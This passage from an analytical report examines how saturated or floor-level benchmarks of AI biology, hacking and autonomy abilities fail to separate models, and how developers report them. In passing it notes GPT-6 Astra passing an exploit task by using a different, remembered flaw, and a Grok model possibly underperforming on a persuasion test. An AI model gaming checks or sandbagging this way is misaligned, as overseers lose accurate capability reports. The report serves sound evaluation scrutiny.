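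So VCT has plenty of headroom, yet it struggles to rank models that are close in ability. With 322 questions and scores around 50%, the standard error of each score is about 2.8 points, and an unpaired gap has to reach nearly 8 points to be significant:

| Comparison | Gap | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.2 points | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) and o3 | 8.2 points | 2.1 |
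| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2 points | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | about 4 points | 1.0 |

The test barely shows a year of progress at OpenAI. Without question-level results, establishing a 4-point gap would take about 1,200 questions. The top VCT scores are still rising slowly, but they look more like stagnation than saturation, as defined earlier.

SecureBio reports a score of 52.0% ± 0.3 for GPT-5.5. It ran the test at least ten times, and this margin seems to cover only the variation between runs. The uncertainty from the selection of the test's 322 questions could be up to nine times as large.

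xAI's VCT scores are much higher than OpenAI's, at 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and 67.4% for Grok 4.6. This is poor evidence that xAI's models know more virology, because the companies may not have run the same test. VCT exists in three formats: choosing one correct option, selecting all the correct ones, and writing a free answer. SecureBio recommends the second, which it also used for the human experts, and which models find harder than the other two. xAI's 2025 cards describe VCT as a multiple-choice test and include only the questions without images. Its 2026 cards describe the test as multimodal but don't name the format.

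If xAI used an easier format, its comparison with the experts' 22.1% also overstates how well its models perform. Someone would have to run both companies' models in the same format to find out.

A model's score can also depend on how people access it. In xAI's tests, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in its web version. VCT has 101 questions without images, so even this 11-point gap is only about 1.7 standard errors.

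xAI cites the small rise in VCT from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 as an example of a limited increase in dual-use ability. On 322 questions, the rise amounts to six more correct answers, or half a standard error. It's compatible with no increase at all, and also with an increase of several points.

### SecureBio's newer tests

SecureBio has made three further question sets. Its *2025 in Review* describes them as non-public and says each covers a different kind of ability that matters for misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test asks about methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on a few groups of viruses that experts consider especially worrying. World-Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

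| Test | GPT-5.5, pre-release (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | about 60% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% | 68% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol set records on the first three tests, according to SecureBio, and outscored every human expert on all four. None of these scores looks close to a ceiling.

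The comparison with experts is less reliable because the experts often answered only part of a test. In April, for example, one expert who answered only two questions on World-Class Bio scored higher than the pre-release GPT-5.5.

Sol's biggest improvement was on World-Class Bio. SecureBio reports that Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. That is about six points above the pre-release version's 53.2%, a difference that further training or a different setup could explain. With only 96 questions, a nine-point lead is about 1.3 standard errors by the unpaired formula. SecureBio has every model's answers from at least ten runs, so it could do a much more sensitive paired comparison. The improvement may well be real, but outsiders can't check that from the published scores.

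Refusals also make it harder to compare developers' models. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen questions and over half of the Molecular Biology ones. SecureBio's adjusted scores leave out refused questions, and Opus 4's were higher than the pre-release GPT-5.5's on both tests. But Opus 4's adjusted Human Pathogen score is based on fewer than a tenth of the questions. A model is likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest.

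Even modest refusal rates can change how models rank. On World-Class Bio, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on those it answered, ahead of the pre-release GPT-5.5 at 53.2%. If refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 would drop to about 48% and fall behind. Neither scoring method measures GPT-5.4's true ability. Testing versions of the models that don't refuse would be better, but only the developers can provide them.

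SecureBio also tested Sol on practical computer tasks. In one test, models have to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, matching or slightly beating every other model. On a protein-design test, it did best on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning.

These results say more than a quiz score about what a model can do for a researcher. They still involve no physical laboratory work.

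### What high scores imply about real risk

Ho and Berg reviewed tests like these for the research group Epoch AI and concluded that the tests don't provide strong evidence that AI can help amateurs build biological weapons. They also thought the results made this too plausible to rule out, and that Anthropic was therefore largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

Their reasoning depends on what each test measures. They compare WMDP's questions to a science quiz, which a model could do very well on without being much use in a laboratory. The WMDP paper also warns that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the knowledge into a working sequence of steps. Scores of around 90% therefore don't show that the models are dangerous, though they do remove the reassurance that a low score would give.

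Ho and Berg give VCT more weight because it targets tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. If the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is having nobody to explain why their cells keep dying, a model that beats specialists at troubleshooting is worrying. This seems right, so a score of 55% on VCT may be more informative about risk than 90% on WMDP.

Developers draw different conclusions from such scores about their own models. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biology and chemistry, while xAI places Grok 4.6 below its safety thresholds.

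Sceptics mainly reply that written tests leave out skills that people learn only through hands-on practice. A model can explain what went wrong with a cell culture, but the person at the bench still has to handle it properly. They also object that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed.

Ho and Berg accept that the existing tests barely address either problem. They doubt that hands-on skills are as decisive as the sceptics think, since virologists discussing these risks don't single them out as the main obstacle. They also point out that many people already have access to a laboratory. Both points are reasonable, but they concern how hard the work is, which scores on question-based tests can't establish.

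In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team reports that the team has validated AI-written protocols in laboratory experiments. This shows that the instructions can work, but not that a beginner could follow them, which is what trials with novices try to measure.

Ho and Berg expect even those trials to leave some doubt. A trial may overstate the danger if its task is too simple or if participants get a working laboratory that an attacker would have to build. It may also understate the danger, because a real attacker could spend far longer than a volunteer and would probably be more determined.

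## Tests of hacking and autonomous work

To measure what a model can do, beyond the knowledge that written questions test, testers give it a computer and a goal, such as recovering a hidden string from a practice system or repairing a program, and use software to check the result. The score depends on the model's ability, but also on how many attempts it gets, how long each may last, whether solutions have leaked and whether every task is possible.

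### Cybench and other contest-style tests

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag contests. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* introduced it in August 2024 with results for eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Its makers wanted a wide range of difficulty, which Cybench's website measures by how long the first human team took to solve each task in the contest. The hardest took nearly 25 hours, according to the website AI World.

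The early models did badly. Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes the launch results task by task, lists one task on which none of the eight completed a single step. Later scores rose quickly:

| Model (developer) | Released | Cybench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | just over 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking (xAI) | November 2025 | 39% |
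| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 100% |

The 17% figure comes from AI World, the 55% figure from TakeOverBench (a site that tracks dangerous capabilities), and xAI's score from LLM Stats' *CyBench* page. The other three figures are Anthropic's own, and the setups differ.

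The number of attempts matters most. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 counts a task as solved if any one of 30 attempts succeeds. A model that solved each task on 10% of its attempts would score about 96% this way. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also scored 100% on single attempts at 35 of the 40 tasks, so the rule doesn't explain Opus 4.6's near-perfect score.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped running Cybench because the test no longer captured changes in its models' capabilities. That is a fair description of Claude's results, but the test may still have been useful for comparing developers, since xAI's model had been 50 points behind Anthropic's in November, a gap of about five standard errors.

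Grok 4.6 scored 39.8% on CVE-Bench, a web-application test, in August 2026. The following month, OpenAI retired CVE-Bench and its own capture-the-flag collection because it considered them saturated. OpenAI runs only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks, so its scores and xAI's aren't strictly comparable, but xAI's models evidently still had room to improve on the test.

As recently as 2025, models scored in the middle of the range on other contest-style suites. *From Scripts to Strategy*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that Claude Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 25. By the end of that year, some practitioners had given up on public tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a founder of the security firm Armadin, who called public tests "totally saturated" after his company's agents beat every one within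 four weeks.

### From floor to ceiling in one step

Models took more than a year to saturate Cybench, but scores on a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser rose most of the way to the maximum with a single new model.

Anthropic built this test with Mozilla from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. The model receives the crashes, sorted into 50 categories, and has to turn one into a working exploit. The target is a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine without some of the browser's usual protections. Anthropic runs five attempts for each category, or 250 in all.

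Claude Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of attempts, Claude Mythos Preview in 70.8% and Claude Mythos 5 in 88.4%, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card. All three used the same supporting software. Opus and Mythos are separate lines of models that Anthropic offered at the same time, so the jump from Opus to Mythos reflects the gap between a weaker and a stronger model rather than progress over time.

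If every attempt were equally hard, the difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 would be about 4.4 units of ability in the Rasch model. That is a big difference, but how big it looks depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Here are two invented suites of 40 tasks, one with every task at difficulty 0 and one with difficulties spread evenly from −6 to 6:

| Ability | Score, equally hard tasks | Score, spread-out tasks | Uncertainty about ability, equally hard | Uncertainty about ability, spread out |
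|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 18% | 1.19 | 0.58 |
| −2 | 12% | 33% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 88% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 98% | 82% | 1.19 | 0.58 |

A model that improves by four units, from −2 to 2, goes from near the floor to near the ceiling of the first suite, but only from 33% to 67% on the second. The second, more spread-out suite is less precise in the middle and would need about three times as many tasks to match the first suite's precision there, but it stays informative for much longer.

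The attempts in the Firefox test probably vary little in difficulty. They start from different categories of crash, but the model can survey all the crashes and choose which to try to exploit. A model that can exploit the easiest crash may therefore succeed from almost any starting point, so the 250 attempts could amount to a few problems tried many times.

The scoring also made the jump look sharper. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program, which earns half a point, but rarely turned that into a full exploit. Someone who saw only the 8.8% might have thought the model was much further from success than it was.

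### ExploitBench and its successor

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how tests near their ceilings confused the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2026. Some people argued that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and their scores on CyberGym were close, at 81.8% and 83.1%. But on ExploitBench, a newer test with more headroom, Mythos Preview scored 69% and GPT-5.5 scored 34%. Some of the confusion also arose because several testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

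ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It awards credit for 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. This partial credit distinguished between the weaker models, but it does not make the top score harder to reach.

Mythos 5 scored 78%, the best result in Anthropic's June card. In September, OpenAI reported 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The near-tie between Mythos 5 and Sol means little, because Anthropic's figure is based on three attempts at each flaw and OpenAI's on five.

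OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of the five attempts succeeds completely, so Astra's 100% doesn't mean that it succeeds every time. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would have a 31 in 32 chance of getting credit for any given flaw, and about a 27% chance of a perfect score across all 41. Astra also got full marks at the lowest reasoning effort tested, so the test couldn't distinguish that setting from the model's best.

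OpenAI's system card gives an example of the suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, but it recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and used that instead. The test counted this as a success.

The private version that OpenAI built in response uses 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The two models' scores on it were very different from those on the original:

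| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |

The fall from 100% to 39% probably reflects changes in the test as well as any memorised answers. The new score counts only full exploits, with no partial credit, and the percentages are consistent with an average over ten attempts at each flaw instead of the best of five. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules. Any of these changes would have lowered the scores even if Astra had never seen the old flaws.

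The perfect score had mainly hidden how much room Astra had to improve and how large its lead over Sol was. On the new test, Astra leads by about 2.4 units in the Rasch model, if the tasks are equally hard. That is probably an overestimate, because OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artefact of a limit of 300 turns per attempt and gives 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits. With the higher score, the lead is about 1.6 units. In the worst case, where each model always succeeds or always fails on a given flaw, that lead would be only 2.1 standard errors.

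The new test also doesn't yet help compare developers, because OpenAI has published no scores on it for Claude or Gemini models and nobody outside the company can run it.

ExploitGym is more useful for comparing these models. It has 869 challenges, gives no partial credit and accepts only exploits of the assigned flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 30.4%, Sol 30.3% and Claude Opus 5 22.0%. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is about five standard errors, while Fable 5.1 and Sol are level. Fable 5.1 was tested in its Mythos version, which has fewer safeguards. OpenAI removed a six-hour limit for its own models, which it says made little difference.

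However, ExploitGym has less headroom than its scores suggest. Its developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in the default setting. If the ceiling is 65%, Astra has already solved about two-thirds of the solvable tasks.

New tests can also be nearly saturated when developers first report them. OpenAI added SRE-Bench to its safety reporting with Astra. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on single attempts and 99.2% within four attempts.

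### METR's time horizon

METR places models on a scale of hours instead of reporting a percentage. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person takes. It isn't how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between a second and about 30 hours. METR times people on the tasks where it can and estimates the rest. For each model, it then fits a curve:

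P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter item response model from earlier, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that each AI model has its own slope instead of each question.

To locate h, METR needs tasks that are long enough for the model to fail about half of them. Suppose the only long tasks are five that each take a person 20 hours, and β is 0.6, roughly what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. If those five tasks alone determined the estimate, it would be:

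| Tasks completed out of five | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 10 hours |
| 3 | 39 hours |
| 4 | 202 hours |
| 5 | no upper limit |

One more success multiplies the estimate by four or five. METR's real estimates vary less because it fits all its tasks together, but the same sensitivity to a single success makes their upper limit very large. The many shorter tasks keep the lower limit stable.

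METR's intervals for its time horizon estimates have widened. The limits used to be about half and twice the estimate. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an upper limit of about 60 hours.

The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is also sensitive to small decisions. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Excluding publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks it did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

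Better results on easy tasks can perversely lower a model's time horizon. When METR hypothetically counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50% for longer. Replacing those failures with successes lets the curve drop more steeply.

Errors in the human times probably also inflate the longest horizons. By METR's analysis, a researcher's estimate of a task's length is within a factor of four of the true value only about 80% of the time, and many of the longest estimates are likely to be too high. Capping every task at eight hours lowers recent models' horizons by 10–15%. METR finds that most reasonable alternatives give horizons within the published intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

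The ranking of two models by time horizon may be more certain than the estimate of either model's horizon. METR calculates each model's confidence interval separately, but the models attempt mostly the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would remove much of the uncertainty they share.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results, the first model with an estimated time horizon above 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements in that range are unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best ones then known, but it no longer gives precise figures above 16 hours.

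Longer tasks would help, though perhaps only briefly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the February rate, a suite with tasks four times as long would take about nine months longer to saturate.

Saturation also affects tests with shorter tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, which shortens the horizon to minutes. Astra nearly saturated the test suite, and the estimate ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

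### A staff survey in place of a test

Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had argued that earlier models were below this threshold because they failed tests of AI research tasks, but Opus 4.6 passed most of those tests. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had judged that a human expert would need 40 hours to make it run 300 times faster.

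Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests could no longer help to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

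Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't said "unlikely". It reports that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Its final count was zero out of 16.

Anthropic had plausible reasons for using a survey. The threshold concerns weeks of loosely defined work, which short tasks don't test, and Anthropic thought that measuring the model's effects on real research could be cheaper and eventually more accurate than building another fixed test. Staff also gave specific reasons for their answers, saying that Opus 4.6 struggled to manage week-long tasks, revise its plans and keep track of large codebases, though several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job.

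Anthropic did not present the result as conclusive either. It said the model was in a "gray zone" and prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. It already had the security measures required at that level. An error in the survey would therefore have mattered less.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged the survey to be weak evidence. The lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would give the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because its own experiments had shown that developers are bad at estimating AI's effect on their work.

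METR had smaller complaints about the sample size and the wording. Staff read in the survey that it would help decide whether to rule out the threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers could also have biased the result, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five did not directly answer the question even after the follow-up, so "15 out of 16" would be more accurate than Anthropic's count.

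In its review, METR also makes the more basic objection that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Even a perfect survey about full replacement wouldn't rule out such a speedup.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a whole field. The second reason seems stronger, because METR's time horizon gave little information about the model's upper limit. But evidence from public use exists only after release, so it couldn't have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

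In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz also accepted the release decision, but argued that the system behind it had broken down and that other companies' systems were worse. He endorsed a complaint by Peter Wildeford, who called Anthropic's justification flimsy and objected that Claude models had done much of the evaluation work. Anthropic acknowledges using Opus 4.6 to debug its own tests under time pressure, but doesn't think this created a significant risk.

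When OpenAI assessed Astra in September 2026, it could still cite a test on which it says the model scored below its indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. The test has 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them, or 78.05%. If the nine it missed are no harder than the rest, a model one unit more able would solve about 37, leaving four.

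## Do developers favour tests at the ceiling or the floor?

There is no good evidence yet that developers as a group favour uninformative tests. They have something to gain from such tests, and some still report ones that barely separate models. But the same companies also report harder tests, and they have ordinary reasons for keeping the old ones. A study comparing the tests developers reported with those they could have reported could settle the question, but nobody appears to have published one.

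### What a developer could gain

A test at the floor helps a developer argue that its model is below a capability threshold. If the test is much harder than the harmful task, even a dangerous model will score near zero, and the developer can present that score as reassuring.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an argument from a low score, though on an easy test. In MakeMeSay, which OpenAI developed, one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a weaker Grok model, and xAI concluded that it did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. The simplicity of the test helps this argument, because failing an easy test is more reassuring than failing a hard one. But Grok 4 had won 13% of its games, so xAI may not have got the newer model to perform at its best.

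AISI was more cautious when Claude Opus 5 failed to finish AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. In findings that Anthropic published with the model, AISI drew "no strong conclusion" about the model's ability to attack such systems.

A test at the ceiling supports a different argument, that a new model is no more dangerous than those already available. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this comparison a relative capability assessment and lists it as a common method. The method is reasonable if the test can show that one model is more capable than another.

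In April 2026, xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on Cybench, and inferred that it didn't substantially increase cybersecurity risk. The premise was true, since Grok 4.20 scored 53% and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 100% two months earlier. But once the best score is 100%, no later model can exceed it, however good it is at hacking, so the same argument could be made for any later model.

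Saturation also helps developers that are behind, because it hides who leads. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) gives an example from general tests. Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scored 98.6% on MATH-500, within the range of 2025's leading models. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, it scored 11.2%, against 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. Both of Sarvam-105B's scores are public, but a reader who saw only the MATH-500 score would miss the gap.

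A company that leads in a dangerous ability might welcome tests that hide its lead, because it would attract less scrutiny. Epoch AI found that nearly saturated tests hid Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

High scores are also good publicity, especially on a test that recently looked hard. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important marketing tool, and its main example shows that a score needn't be near the ceiling to be useful for marketing. When OpenAI announced o3 in late 2024, it advertised the model's result on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. According to the paper, OpenAI had helped pay for the test and had agreed with the test's makers to keep the funding secret until the announcement.

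Reporting that a model has saturated hacking tests can serve as both a warning about the model and an advertisement for it. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of the company's hacking tests, and cited the model's abilities as a reason to restrict access to it.

These incentives can explain almost any choice a developer makes. If it keeps a saturated test, it may be hiding a difference between models. If it switches to a harder one, the lower score makes its model look safer. If it reports a new record, it may be advertising. So the fact that a choice would benefit a developer is very weak evidence that the developer made it for that reason.

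### Ordinary reasons for the same choices

One innocent reason to keep an old test is to compare new models with earlier ones. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 gives scores for that model and Grok 4 on the same nine tests of dual-use abilities (those with both harmful and legitimate uses), and dropping a test would end that comparison. Old tests can also remain informative for one company after they have become too easy for other companies' models. For example, xAI's score on FigQA, the figure-reading part of LAB-Bench, rose from 29% with Grok 4 to 66% with Grok 4.20.

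A company may also have named a test in its safety policy. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) listed WMDP, VCT, Cybench and BioLP-bench (a test of faulty biology protocols) as benchmarks that xAI used, and included benchmark results in the information xAI might share after major releases. If xAI had dropped WMDP because the scores were too high, critics could have accused it of hiding bad news.

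Practicality also affects which tests developers use. Ho and Berg suggest that developers use saturated biology tests partly because running an existing test is easier than making a new one. Laboratory trials with human participants would provide much stronger evidence, but Ho and Berg think developers might manage them about every six months rather than for every model. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its risk assessment. Even automated tests can be difficult to run. Anthropic used only 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks because of problems with its infrastructure.

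Secrecy leads developers to publish more about old tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that developers may withhold example questions in case they help an attacker. They can discuss WMDP freely because it is already public. A developer might therefore rely mainly on hard private tests but report mostly easy public ones. Secrecy doesn't excuse every omission, though, because Ho and Berg found that developers also left out details that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores on a test.

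Developers sometimes use a saturated test because they have no better one. *The Benchmark Trap* gives this as one reason benchmarks stay in use, and it seems especially plausible for hazardous biology, where writing good questions takes scarce specialists. A test may also have room for higher scores when a developer chooses it but be saturated by the time the model is ready. Anthropic's best Cybench score, for example, rose from 55% to about 100% in five months.

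### The missing thresholds behind Grok 4.6

In August 2026, xAI wrote that Grok 4.6 was below its safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge, and referred readers to its framework for the thresholds. The version in force since 30 June, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), gives no numerical capability threshold and names no benchmark. It mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" without defining them, and leaves the final decision to an overall judgement of the evidence.

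The December 2025 version did set a numerical threshold for biology and chemistry, but it was based on refusals. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions from an internal set. A model that knew enough to help build a weapon could therefore pass by refusing every question.

The only xAI thresholds tied to scores on hazardous-knowledge tests are in xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), published that February, and these were only examples:

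| Test | Example threshold | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4.6, without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 67.4% |
| WMDP biology | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 90.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 90.1% |

In the draft, xAI used these limits to judge whether safeguards were adequate, so a model could meet them by refusing to answer. That is how xAI could propose limits below what GPT-4 had already scored. The Grok 4.6 scores measure knowledge and come from tests with the safeguards turned off, so it would be unfair to say that the model broke the limits.

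xAI may have score thresholds that it hasn't published. If so, the one for WMDP biology must be above 90.0%, and the one for VCT above 67.4%, which is three times the experts' average. The WMDP threshold would be hard to justify, because the test's ceiling may be only around 93.5%, and even a model that knew all the material would then barely cross the threshold.

xAI also describes the result as showing limited help for "an already-trained actor". That leaves out the people whom OpenAI's High threshold is about, novices who don't have the training.

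The thresholds are a bigger problem than the choice of tests, which mixes saturated and unsaturated ones. Alongside WMDP, xAI reported VCT, CVE-Bench (39.8%), and an internal companion to VCT called Biosecurity VCT (47.8%). xAI would have left these three out if it had wanted to show only saturated tests.

Still, Grok 4.6 scores higher on dangerous-capability tests than on general tests. The sections on hacking, biology and chemistry give 11 capability scores, and five are above 80%. The sections on coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search include 18 tests with accuracy or success scores in per cent, and only two are above 80%. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07 for this difference, or 0.29 if the three parts of WMDP count as one test. This is weak evidence at most, and the difference has a good innocent explanation. Companies and universities produce new coding tests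 all the time, while few people write hazardous-biology tests and they can't publish all the questions.

xAI's choice of comparisons may matter more. Its charts for coding and office work show rival models, including many that beat Grok 4.6. The biology and chemistry tables show only Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. The card for Grok 4.20, four months earlier, also listed human baselines for six of these tests, and Grok 4.6's card has none. A reader can't tell from it that 67.4% on VCT is far above the experts' score.

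Leaving out Grok 4.20 also makes Grok 4.6's progress look larger. Grok 4.6 gained about seven points over Grok 4.5 on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but Grok 4.20 had already scored 91% on them in April, so the gain only brought xAI back to roughly its April score. None of this shows intent, since comparing a model with its immediate predecessor is normal.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

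Anthropic changed its hacking tests several times in 2026 and usually said why:

| Model | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Kept Cybench and CyberGym, added Firefox 147 | Cybench was no longer informative enough, and the other two were closer to real work |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Dropped Cybench | It no longer captured changes in ability |
| Opus 5 (July) | Dropped CyberGym, added ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench | CyberGym was saturated |

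The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still included ExploitGym and Firefox 147, along with ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz, an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software.

This looks like a company replacing tests as its models outgrow them, but it is debatable whether CyberGym was saturated. Anthropic used the word to mean that the best models reach maximum or near-maximum scores, yet the best published scores were still about 12 points below the test's likely ceiling. xAI still reported CyberGym scores the following month.

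Switching from CyberGym to ExploitGym did not improve Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on CyberGym, which might make the switch look suspicious, but Sol also scored higher than Opus 5 on ExploitGym.

The harder tests did help Anthropic argue that Opus 5 was less dangerous than Mythos 5. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 52.4% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. On nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private test of multi-stage attacks, Opus 5 scored 33.7% and Mythos 5 scored 47.0%. The Firefox gap is large, but nine challenges are too few to establish the CyScenarioBench gap. The two models might have scored the same on a saturated test, so a developer that wants to show its model is weaker than an existing one needs a test with headroom.

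The gap between two models on OSS-Fuzz can depend on which result the developer reports. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 achieved the top grade on four targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic published both results and concluded that Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them.

Anthropic also published results from AISI, which tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated network attacks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended networks. The early version finished one of the attacks in eight of ten attempts, a rate comparable to the other two models'. These results may differ from the evidence that Opus 5 was weaker because breaking into a badly configured network takes different abilities from writing a browser exploit. Anthropic printed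 AISI's findings word for word, although it could have summarised them or asked AISI for permission to leave them out if it had wanted to report only evidence that Opus 5 was weaker.

Anthropic's biology assessment of Opus 5 is harder to check. On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in biology.

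OpenAI has replaced some saturated tests of how its models handle disallowed content, such as requests for help with violence. The new tests use cases that its existing models were getting wrong. This restores headroom, but the choice of cases affects later comparisons. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts. If OpenAI collects the 100 or so that it fails and tests the same model on them again, the model will pass about 90. It will seem to have improved from 0% to 90%, although it hasn't changed. Real failures are less random than this, so the effect would be smaller. A rival's model would also have an advantage on these cases, because OpenAI didn't choose them for being hard for that model.

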